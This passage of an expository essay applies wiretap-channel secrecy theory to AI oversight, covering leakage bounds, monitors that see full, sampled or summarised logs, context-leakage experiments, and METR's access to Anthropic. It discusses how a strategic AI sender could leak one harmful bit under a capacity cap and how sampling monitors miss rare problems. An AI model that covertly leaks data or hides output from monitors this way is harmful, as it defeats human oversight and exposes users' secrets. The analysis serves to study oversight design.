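The definition allows an eavesdropper to learn the message's length. A service whose refusals take one line and whose advice takes three pages would therefore have to pad its replies to the same length to hide which kind it sent. None of these standards hides the existence of a message, which is a separate goal from confidentiality.

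Proofs usually use a simpler test. The eavesdropper names two messages of equal length, the sender flips a fair coin to choose which one to transmit, and the eavesdropper guesses which was sent. The distinguishing advantage δ is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1, so it runs from 0 for guesswork to 1 for certainty. It always lies between the semantic advantage and twice that value. An eavesdropper who can compute f(M) from the signal can also tell two messages apart by checking which of them has the computed value. Conversely, telling two equally likely messages apart is itself a case of computing a function of the message.

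Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy's main equivalence links guessing to bits. If L is the worst-case leakage in bits and c is the number of digits transmitted, then

δ ≤ √(2L) and L ≤ 2δ log₂(2ᶜ/δ).

The ten-digit parity code described earlier leaks 0.0083 bits, so the square-root bound puts δ at no more than 0.129. The true value is 0.107. Because of the square root, leakages that look negligible can still matter. With a hundredth of a bit, an eavesdropper can guess an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer correctly about 56% of the time. Reducing that to 50.1% requires cutting the leakage to about three millionths of a bit. The bound on L in terms of δ grows with c, so a small δ guarantees a small leakage only if δ shrinks faster than the blocks grow. It usually does, because good schemes make δ shrink exponentially.

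The table ranks the standards from weakest to strongest, in the order given by *Identification Under the Semantic Effective Secrecy Constraint* (2025).

| Standard | Requirement as blocks grow | Messages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak secrecy | Leakage per digit tends to 0 | Uniformly random |
| Strong secrecy | Total leakage tends to 0 | Uniformly random |
| Semantic security, or its equivalent, mutual-information security | Advantage, or worst-case leakage, tends to 0 | Any distribution |
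| Perfect secrecy | Leakage is exactly 0 | Any distribution |

Moving from strong secrecy to semantic security barely lowers the rate on an ordinary wiretap channel. Fewer than half the messages can leak more than twice the average, so a sender who never uses the worse half loses one message bit per block and keeps the worst-case leakage below twice the old average. In the example with the repeated digit, banning two strings would have been enough. *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* proves that the capacities for strong secrecy and semantic security are also equal when a jammer varies the noise from digit to digit. It also constructs a system with a positive capacity for strong secrecy and none for semantic security, but only by giving the adversary a number of possible channels that grows doubly exponentially with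 block length.

Goldfeld, Cuff and Permuter (2015), in *Semantic-Security Capacity for Wiretap Channels of Type II*, studied an eavesdropper who picks a fixed fraction of the digits and reads them perfectly. The capacity is the same as if the digits had been picked at random. If the main channel has no errors and the eavesdropper may read any 40% of the digits, the sender can send 0.6 secret bits per digit.

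### Explicit codes

Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy also built schemes that a computer can run. When the main channel is error-free, the sender transmits a random string and a random hash function, then the message encrypted with a one-time pad, which is the hash of the random string. The authorised reader receives the string exactly and can recompute the pad, but the eavesdropper's copy contains errors and produces the wrong pad. Sending the random string uses part of the transmission, so the rate falls short of the secrecy capacity.

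Bellare and Tessaro (2012), in *Polynomial-Time, Semantically-Secure Encryption Achieving the Secrecy Capacity*, closed that gap. Take the earlier example, in which the reader gets 5% of the digits wrong and the eavesdropper 20%. For blocks of 1,000 digits, and ignoring the margins that finite blocks need, the scheme works like this:

1. The sender picks a random string A of 714 bits, protects it with an ordinary error-correcting code and transmits it once.
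2. For each block, the sender takes 436 message bits, appends 278 fresh random bits and multiplies the result by A. The multiplication uses finite-field arithmetic, in which division by any string other than all zeros is possible.
3. The sender protects the product with the same error-correcting code and transmits it.
4. The reader corrects the errors, divides by A and discards the last 278 bits.

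Dividing by A and keeping 436 bits applies a hash function of the kind used in privacy amplification, which the sender runs in reverse. The eavesdropper may know A. Sending A uses about 1% of the rate over 100 blocks.

A designer can't build a secret code for an error-free line and add error correction later, because the error correction also removes errors from the eavesdropper's copy. Coset coding, however, often needs no change. If the tap affects 0s and 1s symmetrically, every message is equally exposed, so secrecy for random messages extends to all messages.

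Hänggi, Méndez Veiga and Wang (2024), in *Security for Adversarial Wiretap Channels*, relaxed the assumption that the noise stays the same from digit to digit. Schemes like Bellare and Tessaro's remain secure on certain symmetric channels even if an adversary chooses the order of better and worse conditions, as long as the number of each is fixed. In practical work on radio links, the first implementation of a semantically secure wiretap code kept secrecy and error correction in separate modules, according to *Identification Codes and Post-Shannon Communication* (2026). *Exploiting Beamforming for Enforcing Semantic Secrecy in 5G NR mmWave Communications* (2025) takes the same modular approach to high-frequency 5G signals.

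Short blocks are still a problem. In *Finite-Length Empirical Comparison of Polar, PAC, and Invertible-Extractor Secrecy Codes*, Mandalapu, Kann and colleagues (2026) calculated upper bounds on leakage for blocks of 256 digits when the reader's error rate is 5%. If the eavesdropper's error rate is 20%, a polar code carries 92 message bits and leaks at most 46. At 40%, it carries 121 bits and leaks at most 7. Even for 7 bits, the square-root formula gives δ ≤ 3.7, which is uninformative because δ can never exceed 1. The true leakage may be far lower, but the calculation doesn't establish that. Bellare and Tessaro's scheme has a proven δ below one in a million at 512 digits, but on one pair of channels it carries only about 21 message bits per block, where the capacity formula would allow 471.

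### When a small leak does great harm

If some leakage is unavoidable, a designer needs to know how much damage it can do. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how to stop a service program from passing a customer's confidential data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks every unauthorised route, the owner must still receive a copy of the bill, and the amount could encode something about the data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leakage to "a few bits or tens of bits". He would remove it completely by letting the customer calculate the bill from published rules and letting the service refuse the job. Where closing a route is impractical, a customer who can accept some leakage may settle for a cap on the route's capacity.

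Letting a regulator, but not the operator, read an AI system's answers is a confinement problem. The user is the customer, the AI system is the service and the operator is the service's owner. The operator still has to charge for the work, and if the charge depends on the length of the answers, the operator learns something about them.

A cap of ten bits sounds safe. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that it may not be, because a limit on leaked bits is not a limit on harm. The argument has four premises:

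1. **Some capacity remains.** A customer who can check only that a bill is roughly plausible can't force the leakage to zero and still use the service.
2. **One short fact carries much of the harm.** Examples are whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. Either fact may take a single bit.
3. **The sender can pick out that fact.** A conventional program has no reason to leak a credit score instead of an arbitrary fragment of the record. A strategic sender, one that reasons about consequences, might have one.
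4. **The recipient knows which fact to expect.** If both parties see the same fact as the obvious one to reveal, the signal needs to carry only its value.

Cutting the cap from 1,000 bits to ten then achieves nothing, because the one bit that matters still fits. The fourth premise can be weaker than Schroeder de Witt makes it. Two parties who share only a numbered list of 1,000 possible facts need ten extra bits to indicate which one they mean, and Lampson's "tens of bits" would cover that. One could object that this is just data compression, which the classical theory always allowed. Schroeder de Witt agrees that it is compression but says the danger comes from a sender who chooses what to keep according to the damage it will do.

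A small leak does imply limited harm, in his account, if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Wyner's model satisfies the condition on the sender because the sender wants to keep the secret and follows a published code. Schroeder de Witt argues that we cannot assume this of AI agents that learned their behaviour from data. The capacity condition can protect against a sender who wants to leak, but only if the cap is very low. If the total capacity is a hundredth of a bit, the recipient can guess an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact correctly at most about 56% of the time, whatever signal the sender chooses.

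Suppose an AI system handles the records of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain condition. Naming all 100 takes about 800 bits. A cap of 450 bits appears to meet the capacity condition because it is well below the entropy of the full list, but it leaves room to name 50 patients with certainty. Naming one takes 14 bits. If both parties already have a particular patient in mind, the entropy of that person's diagnosis is only 0.081 bits. The capacity condition therefore has to be applied to the smallest harmful disclosure, and the cap has to be far below the entropy of that disclosure.

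Long records are easier to protect when the harm is spread across them. Suppose a novelist uses an AI system to edit an unpublished book of 600,000 characters, or about 1.2 million bits at two bits per character. A cap of 1,000 bits would let the equivalent of 500 characters leak, too few for a rival to publish the book. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary limits on capacity work in such cases. But 500 characters are enough to reveal how the novel ends, so a cap that prevents one kind of harm can still allow another. The advice about a settlement offer may run to three pages, but the former employer needs only the one bit that reveals whether the user has been told to accept.

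## Whether a monitor of AI outputs has the worse channel

In arrangement 1, the operator reads an AI system's outputs and a third-party monitor does not. Without a key, this depends on the monitor having a worse view of the outputs than the authorised reader. Wyner's wiretapper listens through "a second noisy channel", but a monitor of AI outputs usually has a text file, without that noise.

### A monitor with the full transcript

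Because computers copy text without error, a monitor with the full transcript has exactly what the authorised reader has. Then Z = Y, and Csiszár and Körner's formula gives

C_s = max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)]

= max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Y)] = 0.

This rules out every code that works without a key. Longer blocks and extra randomness don't help, and deliberate noise degrades the output equally for the reader and the monitor.

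The sender and the reader can't overcome this by talking back and forth in public. Maurer and Wolf give an upper limit of I(X;Y|Z) on the rate at which two parties can create a secret key that way, where X and Y are what the parties hold and Z is what the eavesdropper holds. When Z = Y, the limit is zero, because Y contains nothing new for an eavesdropper who already has it.

The argument holds only if the reader has nothing the monitor lacks. A key would violate this condition, and ordinary context can too. If the answer is "Take the second one", a monitor who receives the outputs but not the prompts doesn't know what the second one is. The user's question then works like a key, though a poor one, since longer answers tend to repeat the question. The zero-capacity result therefore applies fully only if the monitor also receives the prompts.

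### Samples, redactions and summaries

Many monitors get less than the full transcript. If the operator samples, redacts or summarises a log before handing it over, the monitor's copy is a processed version of the original. The monitor's channel is then degraded in Wyner's sense, and the secrecy capacity is usually positive. But capacity measures what a purpose-built code could achieve. Ordinary text isn't coded this way, so how much it reveals to the monitor depends on how the operator sampled, redacted or summarised it.

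A monitor that randomly samples one conversation in a thousand sees the sampled conversations in full and nothing of the rest. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and 5,000 of them contain the same piece of bad advice. The chance that the sample misses all 5,000 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If only 100 contain it, the sample misses them all about 90% of the time. Sampling therefore reliably finds common problems but usually misses rare ones. Only 0.1% of the text leaks on average, but users whose conversations are sampled have no secrecy in those conversations.

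Redaction breaks Wyner's premise that the noise is independent of the message. If software blacks out every sentence that mentions a medical condition, each black bar shows that the user mentioned one.

A summary is even less like noise. Three pages of advice about a settlement offer might contain 9,000 characters. The 17-character summary "advised to reject" discards nearly all of that text but keeps the recommendation. A channel that erased all but 17 characters at random would leave only scattered letters.

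### Ozarow and Wyner's second wiretap channel

The wiretap model closest to a sampled log is in Ozarow and Wyner's *Wire-tap channel II* (1984). The sender encodes K data bits into N bits and transmits them without noise. An intruder chooses any μ of the N bits and sees them perfectly. Ozarow and Wyner worked out how uncertain the best encoder can keep the intruder about the data.

Silva and Kschischang (2008), in *Security for Wiretap Networks via Rank-Metric Codes*, give a short proof of the limit. The transmitted string X determines the message M, so the intruder can't be more uncertain about M than about X. The only part of X still unknown is the N − μ symbols that the intruder didn't see. Measured in symbols,

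H(M|Z) ≤ H(X|Z) ≤ N − μ.

At most N − μ message symbols can therefore stay secret. Ozarow and Wyner's coset coding reaches this limit if each symbol can take enough different values.

A small example hides two numbers from anyone who sees any two of four symbols. All the numbers run from 0 to 10, and the arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12. Let the secret numbers be 3 and 7. The sender picks two random numbers, say 5 and 9, and transmits four symbols:

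- the first secret plus both random numbers: 3 + 5 + 9 = 17, which wraps to 6
- the second secret plus the first random number and twice the second: 7 + 5 + 18 = 30, which wraps to 8
- the first random number, 5
- the second random number, 9

The reader has all four symbols and subtracts the random numbers. Someone with only two symbols, whichever two, learns nothing about either secret, because every pair of secrets remains equally likely. Someone with three symbols learns something about the secrets. For example, someone with the 6, the 5 and the 9 can work out the 3.

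Without the multiplier 2, both secrets would have the same number added to them, and anyone who saw the first two symbols could subtract one from the other and learn how the secrets differ. Single bits have no such multiplier, since the only choices are 0 and 1. *Derandomizing Codes for the Binary Adversarial Wiretap Channel of Type II* (2023) proves that binary coset codes sending long blocks at the full rate of N − μ bits must leak at least one bit by the standard of semantic security.

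Giving up a little of the rate solves it. Hänggi and colleagues analysed the hash-based scheme described earlier against an observer who picks the digits. If the observer reads any 400 of 1,000 bits and the sender transmits 560 message bits instead of the maximum 600, their bound for a random message is

½ √(2^(560 + 400 − 1000)) = ½ × 2⁻²⁰,

or about one in two million. This is the statistical distance between what the observer knows about the message and knowing nothing. The observer must choose the digits before learning which hash function the sender used, so Hänggi and colleagues suggest sending the hash function last.

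### Why this does not protect ordinary text

An ordinary log has no such randomness. *A Probabilistic Error-Correcting Scheme* combines error correction with secrecy against a partial reader by attaching random padding to the message before encoding it, and notes that no deterministic encoding could provide this secrecy. If each message always produces the same string, the strings for any two messages must differ at some position, and an observer who sees that position can rule out one of the messages.

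The operator would also have to spread the random material across many conversations by encoding the whole day's million answers together. The monitor sees each sampled conversation in full, so a code that mixed up characters only within each conversation would hide nothing from a monitor who knew the code.

Hiding answers from a monitor that samples one in a thousand conversations would take little random data in total, but each user would have to download all of it. A sample from a million conversations contains about 1,000, and the chance that it contains more than 1,200 is below one in a hundred million. The operator could therefore mix 1,200 packets of random data with 998,800 answers, and the monitor would learn essentially nothing about the answers from its sample. But the code adds a mixture of all 1,200 random packets to each answer, so a user would have to download 1.2 megabytes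 of random data to read a one-kilobyte answer. In practice, the random packets would also be a key shared by all the users, and any one of them could make every sampled answer readable by passing the packets to the monitor.

A service has no reason to send its customers answers in this form, and the operator's own log would normally contain the plain text anyway. Systems that exchange data only with other software are different, because nobody needs to read the traffic. A monitor can deal with both cases by demanding complete copies, including the prompts, and plain outputs that it can read without a decoder or a key. Complete copies remove any advantage that a keyless code could gain from gaps in the monitor's view, and plain outputs make even a small sample informative.

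Requiring plain outputs is easier than checking for them, because a text can look plain and still hide information. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists finding theoretical bounds on what natural language can hide as an open problem.

### What poor views have revealed

An operator might hope that a monitor with no access to the sensitive text would learn nothing about it. Recent experiments suggest otherwise.

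Someone who intercepts an encrypted answer sees the sizes and timing of its packets. Many AI services stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how an observer can infer token lengths from packet lengths. The observer learns the length of each token if every packet contains one, but only the total if packets contain several. From the lengths, the observer can tell "yes" from "no" but not "accept" from "reject", which have six letters each. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. The observer could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on a coffee shop's wireless network. The operator can obscure these signals by padding the packets.

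Other experiments involved secrets that are available to a model but never stated in its output. An AI system's context, the text it works from, may include confidential instructions or a customer's records. Everything in the context affects the probability of every token the model produces, even in an answer about something else.

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. They put a four-digit PIN in the model's instructions, told it not to reveal the PIN and asked for ten random even numbers. The observer has a copy of the model and knows the instructions except for the PIN. To test a candidate PIN, the observer inserts it into the instructions and calculates how likely the model would be to produce the same list. The observer then guesses the candidate that makes the list most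 likely.

With four possible PINs and a fifth condition with no PIN, the guess was right for 193 of 250 lists (77.2%), compared with 20% by chance. Fano's inequality, which converts a guesser's error rate into an upper limit on equivocation, implies that a list contained on average at least 1.1 of the 2.3 bits needed to identify the condition.

The researchers also discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%. The filter used the PIN itself, so it was stricter than most redaction could be.

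The model's random choice of numbers acts as noise, but repeated requests average it out, much as several taps on one line would. Bhardwaj and colleagues used about 20 filtered lists for each of 50 new PINs and searched all 10,000 possibilities. They recovered 24 PINs exactly and had the right PIN among their top five guesses for 36. Stronger instructions helped only partly. Warning the model that someone would audit its output for leaks reduced accuracy on the five-way test from 79.2% to 44.0%.

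Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues showed in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) that an observer can recover a secret from a model's replies without access to its weights. They tested eight proprietary models, using only text that any customer would see. The observer first sets up the same model with invented secrets, collects its replies to harmless requests and trains a small decoder to predict the secret from the replies. The decoder then works on replies from a system whose secret the observer doesn't know. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6.

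Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from the model's attempt to keep the secret. A model told to protect the number 47, for example, would tend to avoid it when asked for two-digit numbers, and over many replies its absence would become noticeable. In line with this explanation, the decoder got 64% of digits right for Claude Opus 4.6 when the confidentiality instruction was long and emphatic, but did no better than chance when it was a single terse line. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this mostly reflects the difference between the two models that barely leaked and the other six.

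| | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Fairoze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's access | Model weights and the wording of the instructions | Text only, plus earlier queries to the same model |
| Secret | Four-digit PIN | Numbers of 1, 2, 4 or 8 digits |
| Best exact recovery of four digits | 24 of 50 (Qwen3-8B) | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Weakest results | 1 of 6 PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini, 0 of 6 from OLMo-2-7B | No better than chance at four digits for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast |
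| Requests that leaked little or nothing | Numbers from 1 to 10, where the lists were nearly identical | Open-ended requests and longer conversations |

Both studies tested the observer under favourable conditions. The secrets were short numbers, and the most revealing requests asked for numbers too. Fairoze and colleagues report the best combination of request and decoder for each model, and their observer has to know the secret's length. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, the scores were much less accurate when they came from a model other than the one that wrote the lists. Neither group tried to recover a secret in free text.

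The test by Fairoze and colleagues that most resembled an ordinary service used personal facts. Claude Opus 4.6 performed routine writing tasks with a random selection of facts about one fictional user in its context, such as health conditions and financial events. A trained classifier then judged whether a given fact had been in the context. It detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, with its false-alarm rate set at 2.4%. An AI judge that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. The outputs therefore leaked some information about the context, but the classifier missed most of the facts.

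An auditor can often question the system, whereas Wyner assumed an eavesdropper who only listens. When Fairoze and colleagues let the observer choose each request based on the digits recovered so far, exact recovery of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 44% to 82%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same method lowered exact recovery from 44% with fixed requests to 23%.

### When nobody knows what the observer sees

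The main objection to secrecy from noise is that nobody can certify how bad an unknown observer's channel is. Maurer and Wolf call the assumption that the eavesdropper has a worse channel "unrealistic in general". Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2014), in *On the Continuity of the Secrecy Capacity*, add that a malevolent eavesdropper has a reason to conceal how good its channel is. An operator who supplies a monitor's log knows what is in it but not what else the monitor has obtained, and knows even less about a stranger on the network.

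Information theorists have responded with the compound wiretap channel, in which the true channel can be any member of a known set but stays the same throughout the transmission. The code must work for every channel in the set, so its rate can't exceed the secrecy capacity of the worst case. In the earlier example, the reader had a 5% error rate and the eavesdropper had a 20% error rate, which allowed 0.436 secret bits per digit. If the sender knows only that the eavesdropper's rate lies between 10% and 20%, the code has to protect against an eavesdropper at 10%, and the secrecy capacity falls to h(0.10) − h(0.05) = 0.183 bits per digit. If the eavesdropper's rate might be as low as 5%, it falls to zero.

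Boche and colleagues proved that the capacity of a compound channel changes smoothly with the set of possible channels, so slightly misjudging the set can't make the capacity suddenly collapse. Their numerical bound is loose, however. For binary channels, it allows a shift of 0.05 percentage points in the error rates to change the capacity by up to about 0.1 bits per digit, though the actual change would usually be far smaller. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* replaces a possibly infinite set with a finite list, chosen so that every channel in the set is close to one on the list. Knowing less about the observer means using a longer list, which weakens the guarantee.

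An adversary who can change the channel from one digit to the next poses a harder problem. In this model, called the arbitrarily varying wiretap channel, the adversary is a jammer who may be able to imitate a valid transmission so well that the reader can't tell which message is genuine. The secrecy capacity is then zero. Boche and colleagues showed that a tiny change in the jammer's options can reduce the capacity from a positive value to zero, even when the channel has only two possible states. Sender and reader can prevent this by sharing random bits that the jammer doesn't know, but they then have to coordinate in advance, which is part of what a keyless method was meant to avoid.

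These models help when the operator of an AI system is moderately uncertain about how much of its output a monitor will see. An operator who expects a monitor to see a thousandth of the log could choose a code that also keeps the message secret from a monitor who sees a tenth. But the designer still has to specify which views are possible, and with plain text it is hard to rule out a complete copy. A user can forward a conversation, an employee can copy the log and a court can order the operator to produce it. If the set of possible views includes a complete copy (Z = Y), the keyless secrecy capacity for the whole set is zero.

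## Operator and regulator as two readers of the same output

A monitor with a complete copy defeats arrangement 1, but arrangement 2 requires one. The operator and the regulator both read the outputs, and the sender wants to exclude only outsiders. In the theory, this is a wiretap channel with two authorised readers. The sender transmits one signal, X. The operator receives Y₁, the regulator receives Y₂ and an outsider receives Z. Both authorised readers must recover the whole message, while the outsider learns essentially nothing about it.

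### One message for two readers

When the outsider's channel is a degraded version of both other channels, the secrecy capacity is

C_s = max min{I(X;Y₁) − I(X;Z), I(X;Y₂) − I(X;Z)},

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for X. Each difference is one reader's lead over the outsider. The formula is a special case of a result in Ekrem and Ulukus's *Secrecy Capacity of a Class of Broadcast Channels with an Eavesdropper* (2009), which covers any number of authorised readers.

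The smaller lead sets the limit because a code that works for both readers also works for the weaker one alone. The sender must also use one input distribution for both, which may suit one reader better than the other. Binary symmetric channels avoid this conflict because an even mix of 0s and 1s is best for both readers.

Suppose the operator gets 1% of the digits wrong, the regulator 10% and the outsider 20%. The two leads are

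operator: h(0.20) − h(0.01) = 0.722 − 0.081 = 0.641

regulator: h(0.20) − h(0.10) = 0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253

so the sender can hide 0.253 bits per digit. In a block of 1,000 digits, the outsider's channel can carry 278 bits, and the encoder needs about that many random bits to fill it. The regulator's channel can carry 531 bits, which leaves 253 for the message. The operator's channel could carry another 388, but the sender can't use them for anything that the regulator also has to read.

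| Regulator's error rate (operator 1%, outsider 20%) | Secret bits per digit that both can read |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.641 |
| 5% | 0.436 |
| 10% | 0.253 |
| 15% | 0.112 |
| 19% | 0.020 |
| 20% or more | 0 |

At 20%, the regulator's channel is no better than the outsider's, so the outsider can decode whatever the regulator can. The operator's nearly perfect copy doesn't change this. An operator who garbles the regulator's copy to protect users' privacy therefore makes the shared message harder to keep from outsiders, unless the garbling also affects the outsiders' copies.

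The operator's better reception is useful if the sender has a second message that only the operator needs, such as technical data about the system. Bagherikaram, Motahari and Khandani (2008), in *The Secrecy Rate Region of the Broadcast Channel*, put the two messages in layers. The shared message selects a basic string of digits, and the second message determines which digits are changed. If about 5% of the digits are changed, the changes add a little noise to what the regulator receives. By their formula, a block of 1,000 digits then carries 194 secret bits for both readers and another 187 for the operator. The shared message shrinks from 253 bits to 194, but the total rises to about 380. The outsider learns essentially nothing about either message. The theorem does not guarantee that the operator's extra message is hidden from the regulator.

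The weaker of the two authorised readers can differ from line to line. Suppose the sender has two lines. On the first, the error rate is 1% for the operator, 20% for the outsider and 30% for the regulator. On the second, the operator's and regulator's rates are swapped. Neither line by itself can carry a secret to both. But if the sender transmits the same message on both lines, with fresh random digits on each, the operator reads it from the first line and the regulator from the second, at 0.641 bits for each pair of digits. For such lines, Ekrem and Ulukus add up each authorised reader's leads over the outsider, counting a line where the outsider does better as zero, and take the smaller total as the rate. They advise against using any line on which neither authorised reader has an advantage over the outsider.

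Those results depend on some ordering of the channels. In 2009 the secrecy capacity of a message for several readers over arbitrary channels was still unknown, although Ekrem and Ulukus call it the simplest case. In *On the 3-Receiver Broadcast Channel with Degraded Message Sets and Confidential Messages*, Choo and Wong (2009) studied a sender who has a public message for three readers and a confidential one for only two of them. An AI company might, for example, publish a short notice about an incident and send the details to its regulator. Choo and Wong's upper and lower limits on the confidential rate match if both authorised readers have less noisy channels than the third. As a check on a related formula, they gave one authorised reader exactly the excluded reader's signal, and the secret rates fell to zero.

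A sender who doesn't know exactly what the regulator receives faces nearly the same problem. If the regulator's error rate could be either 10% or 12%, the code has to work at both rates, as if there were two regulators. This is the compound wiretap channel again, with the uncertainty now on the authorised side. If the regulator's rate may be as high as 12% and the outsider's as low as 18%, the secrecy capacity falls from 0.253 to h(0.18) − h(0.12) = 0.151 bits per digit. Likewise, if there are several outsiders who don't pool what they receive, the one with the clearest signal sets the limit.

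Even so, no keyless code can keep the message secret from an outsider who gets an exact copy of the output, so an operator and regulator who want to exclude that person need keys.

### Why the operator can read whatever the regulator can

In arrangement 3, the regulator is the authorised reader and the operator is the excluded one, so Y is now the regulator's copy and Z is the operator's. Suppose the regulator's copy passes through the operator, who may shorten it, redact it or add noise before handing it over. Suppose also that someone offers a keyless code that the regulator can read and the operator can't. The operator can defeat it in four steps:

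1. The operator keeps Z, which is everything that arrived.
2. The operator applies to Z the same processing that produces the regulator's copy. If that processing involves coin tosses, fresh ones will do.
3. The operator runs the regulator's decoder on the result. The decoder is part of the published code and contains no key.
4. The decoder works as often for the operator as it does for the regulator, because the duplicate is related to the message in the same way as the regulator's copy.

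If the regulator gets a yes-or-no answer wrong once in a million times, so does the operator. The operator's remaining uncertainty is then at most h(0.000001), or about 0.00002 bits. The code can hide the answer from the operator no better than it does from the regulator.

Csiszár and Körner's formula gives the same result. By the data-processing inequality, I(V;Y) can't exceed I(V;Z) for any V, so C_s is zero. But the formula concerns long blocks and an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, whereas the simulation argument also applies to a single short message. The simulation takes very little computation, since the operator only has to do the processing and the regulator's decoding. Assuming that the operator has limited computing power therefore doesn't help, unless the regulator has more.

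The argument doesn't strictly require the regulator's copy to pass through the operator. It is enough that the operator could have made a copy like it, in which case Bagherikaram and colleagues call the regulator's channel stochastically degraded. If the operator's error rate is 1% and the regulator's is 10%, an operator who flips 9.2% of the digits at random gets a copy with a 10% error rate. Its errors fall in different places from those in the regulator's copy, but the regulator's decoder works on it just as well. (A sensible operator would skip the flipping and decode the cleaner copy.)

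The third step fails if decoding requires a key that the operator lacks. The second can fail if information reaches the regulator by a separate path, but only if that path starts somewhere the operator can't see. A screenshot that a user sends to the regulator doesn't meet this condition, because it shows an answer that the operator's computers generated. A user's note about what happened after taking the advice does, because the operator never had that information.

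Where an answer originates thus matters more than the route it takes. A company that runs an AI system in the usual way can record the original answer, X, before any noise, redaction or loss. Every other copy is a processed version of X, so no choice of route will give the regulator information the operator lacks.

### What inspectors have received in practice

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, has described in some detail what it received as an outside inspector of AI companies and who supplied the material. However, METR has no legal powers of inspection, and much of what it examined was evidence about the companies' models and research, not customers' conversations.

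*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on an internal report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. A report that a company writes from its own records is a processed version of those records, so the reviewers' view was degraded relative to the company's. A regulator who reads a log exported by an operator also has a degraded view, even if the operator leaves nothing out.

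A direct feed would send outputs straight from the system to the inspector, so nobody could edit a log first. The closest case is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. An inspector who can question a model and read its working may learn far more than one who reads a company's summary.

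A company that hosts the model can record every prompt, chain of thought and reply, and its copy is then identical to the inspector's. An identical copy still counts as degraded in the technical sense, even though no noise has been added. A direct feed to the regulator therefore protects it against a doctored log but hides nothing from the operator.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", intended to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can see about as much on its internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't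 veto METR's publication of its findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. A Ukrainian news report, Syzov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

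This is a much better view than a single report provides, but it is still degraded relative to Anthropic's. The risk teams presumably see only part of what Anthropic holds, and METR sees roughly what they see. If Anthropic gave METR a view equal to its own, that would be ideal for arrangement 2 but would still leave arrangement 3 with a capacity of zero.

Conversations with staff are harder to classify because a company is not really one reader. Syzov reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer might tell METR something that the executives don't know. That conversation is a separate path if the executives are the excluded readers, but if the excluded reader is the whole company, including the engineer, METR has learned nothing the company didn't already know.

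METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public's copy, not just the categories it had announced, but the redactions did not affect METR's copy. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

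As in arrangement 2, Anthropic and METR both hold the evidence, and the public has a degraded copy. The missing material is secret from the public in Wyner's sense, to the extent that the published text doesn't reveal it. But METR's staff have read that material in plain form, and an agreement stops them from repeating it.

Who counts as an outsider is also disputed. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee covering business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy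 by 11 December, arguing that the case against publishing the material did not apply to showing it to the committee in private. He was in effect asking Anthropic to treat the committee as a second authorised reader.

An inspector with a degraded view can still disagree with the operator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, all from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

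A more serious weakness is that the operator controls whether the inspector has a channel. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected, a month before the October announcement, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If a company ends access, the inspector receives nothing, so the rate of the shared message falls to zero. A legal right to inspect would address this objection but would not give the regulator a better copy than the operator's.

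### Unread logs and rules against reading

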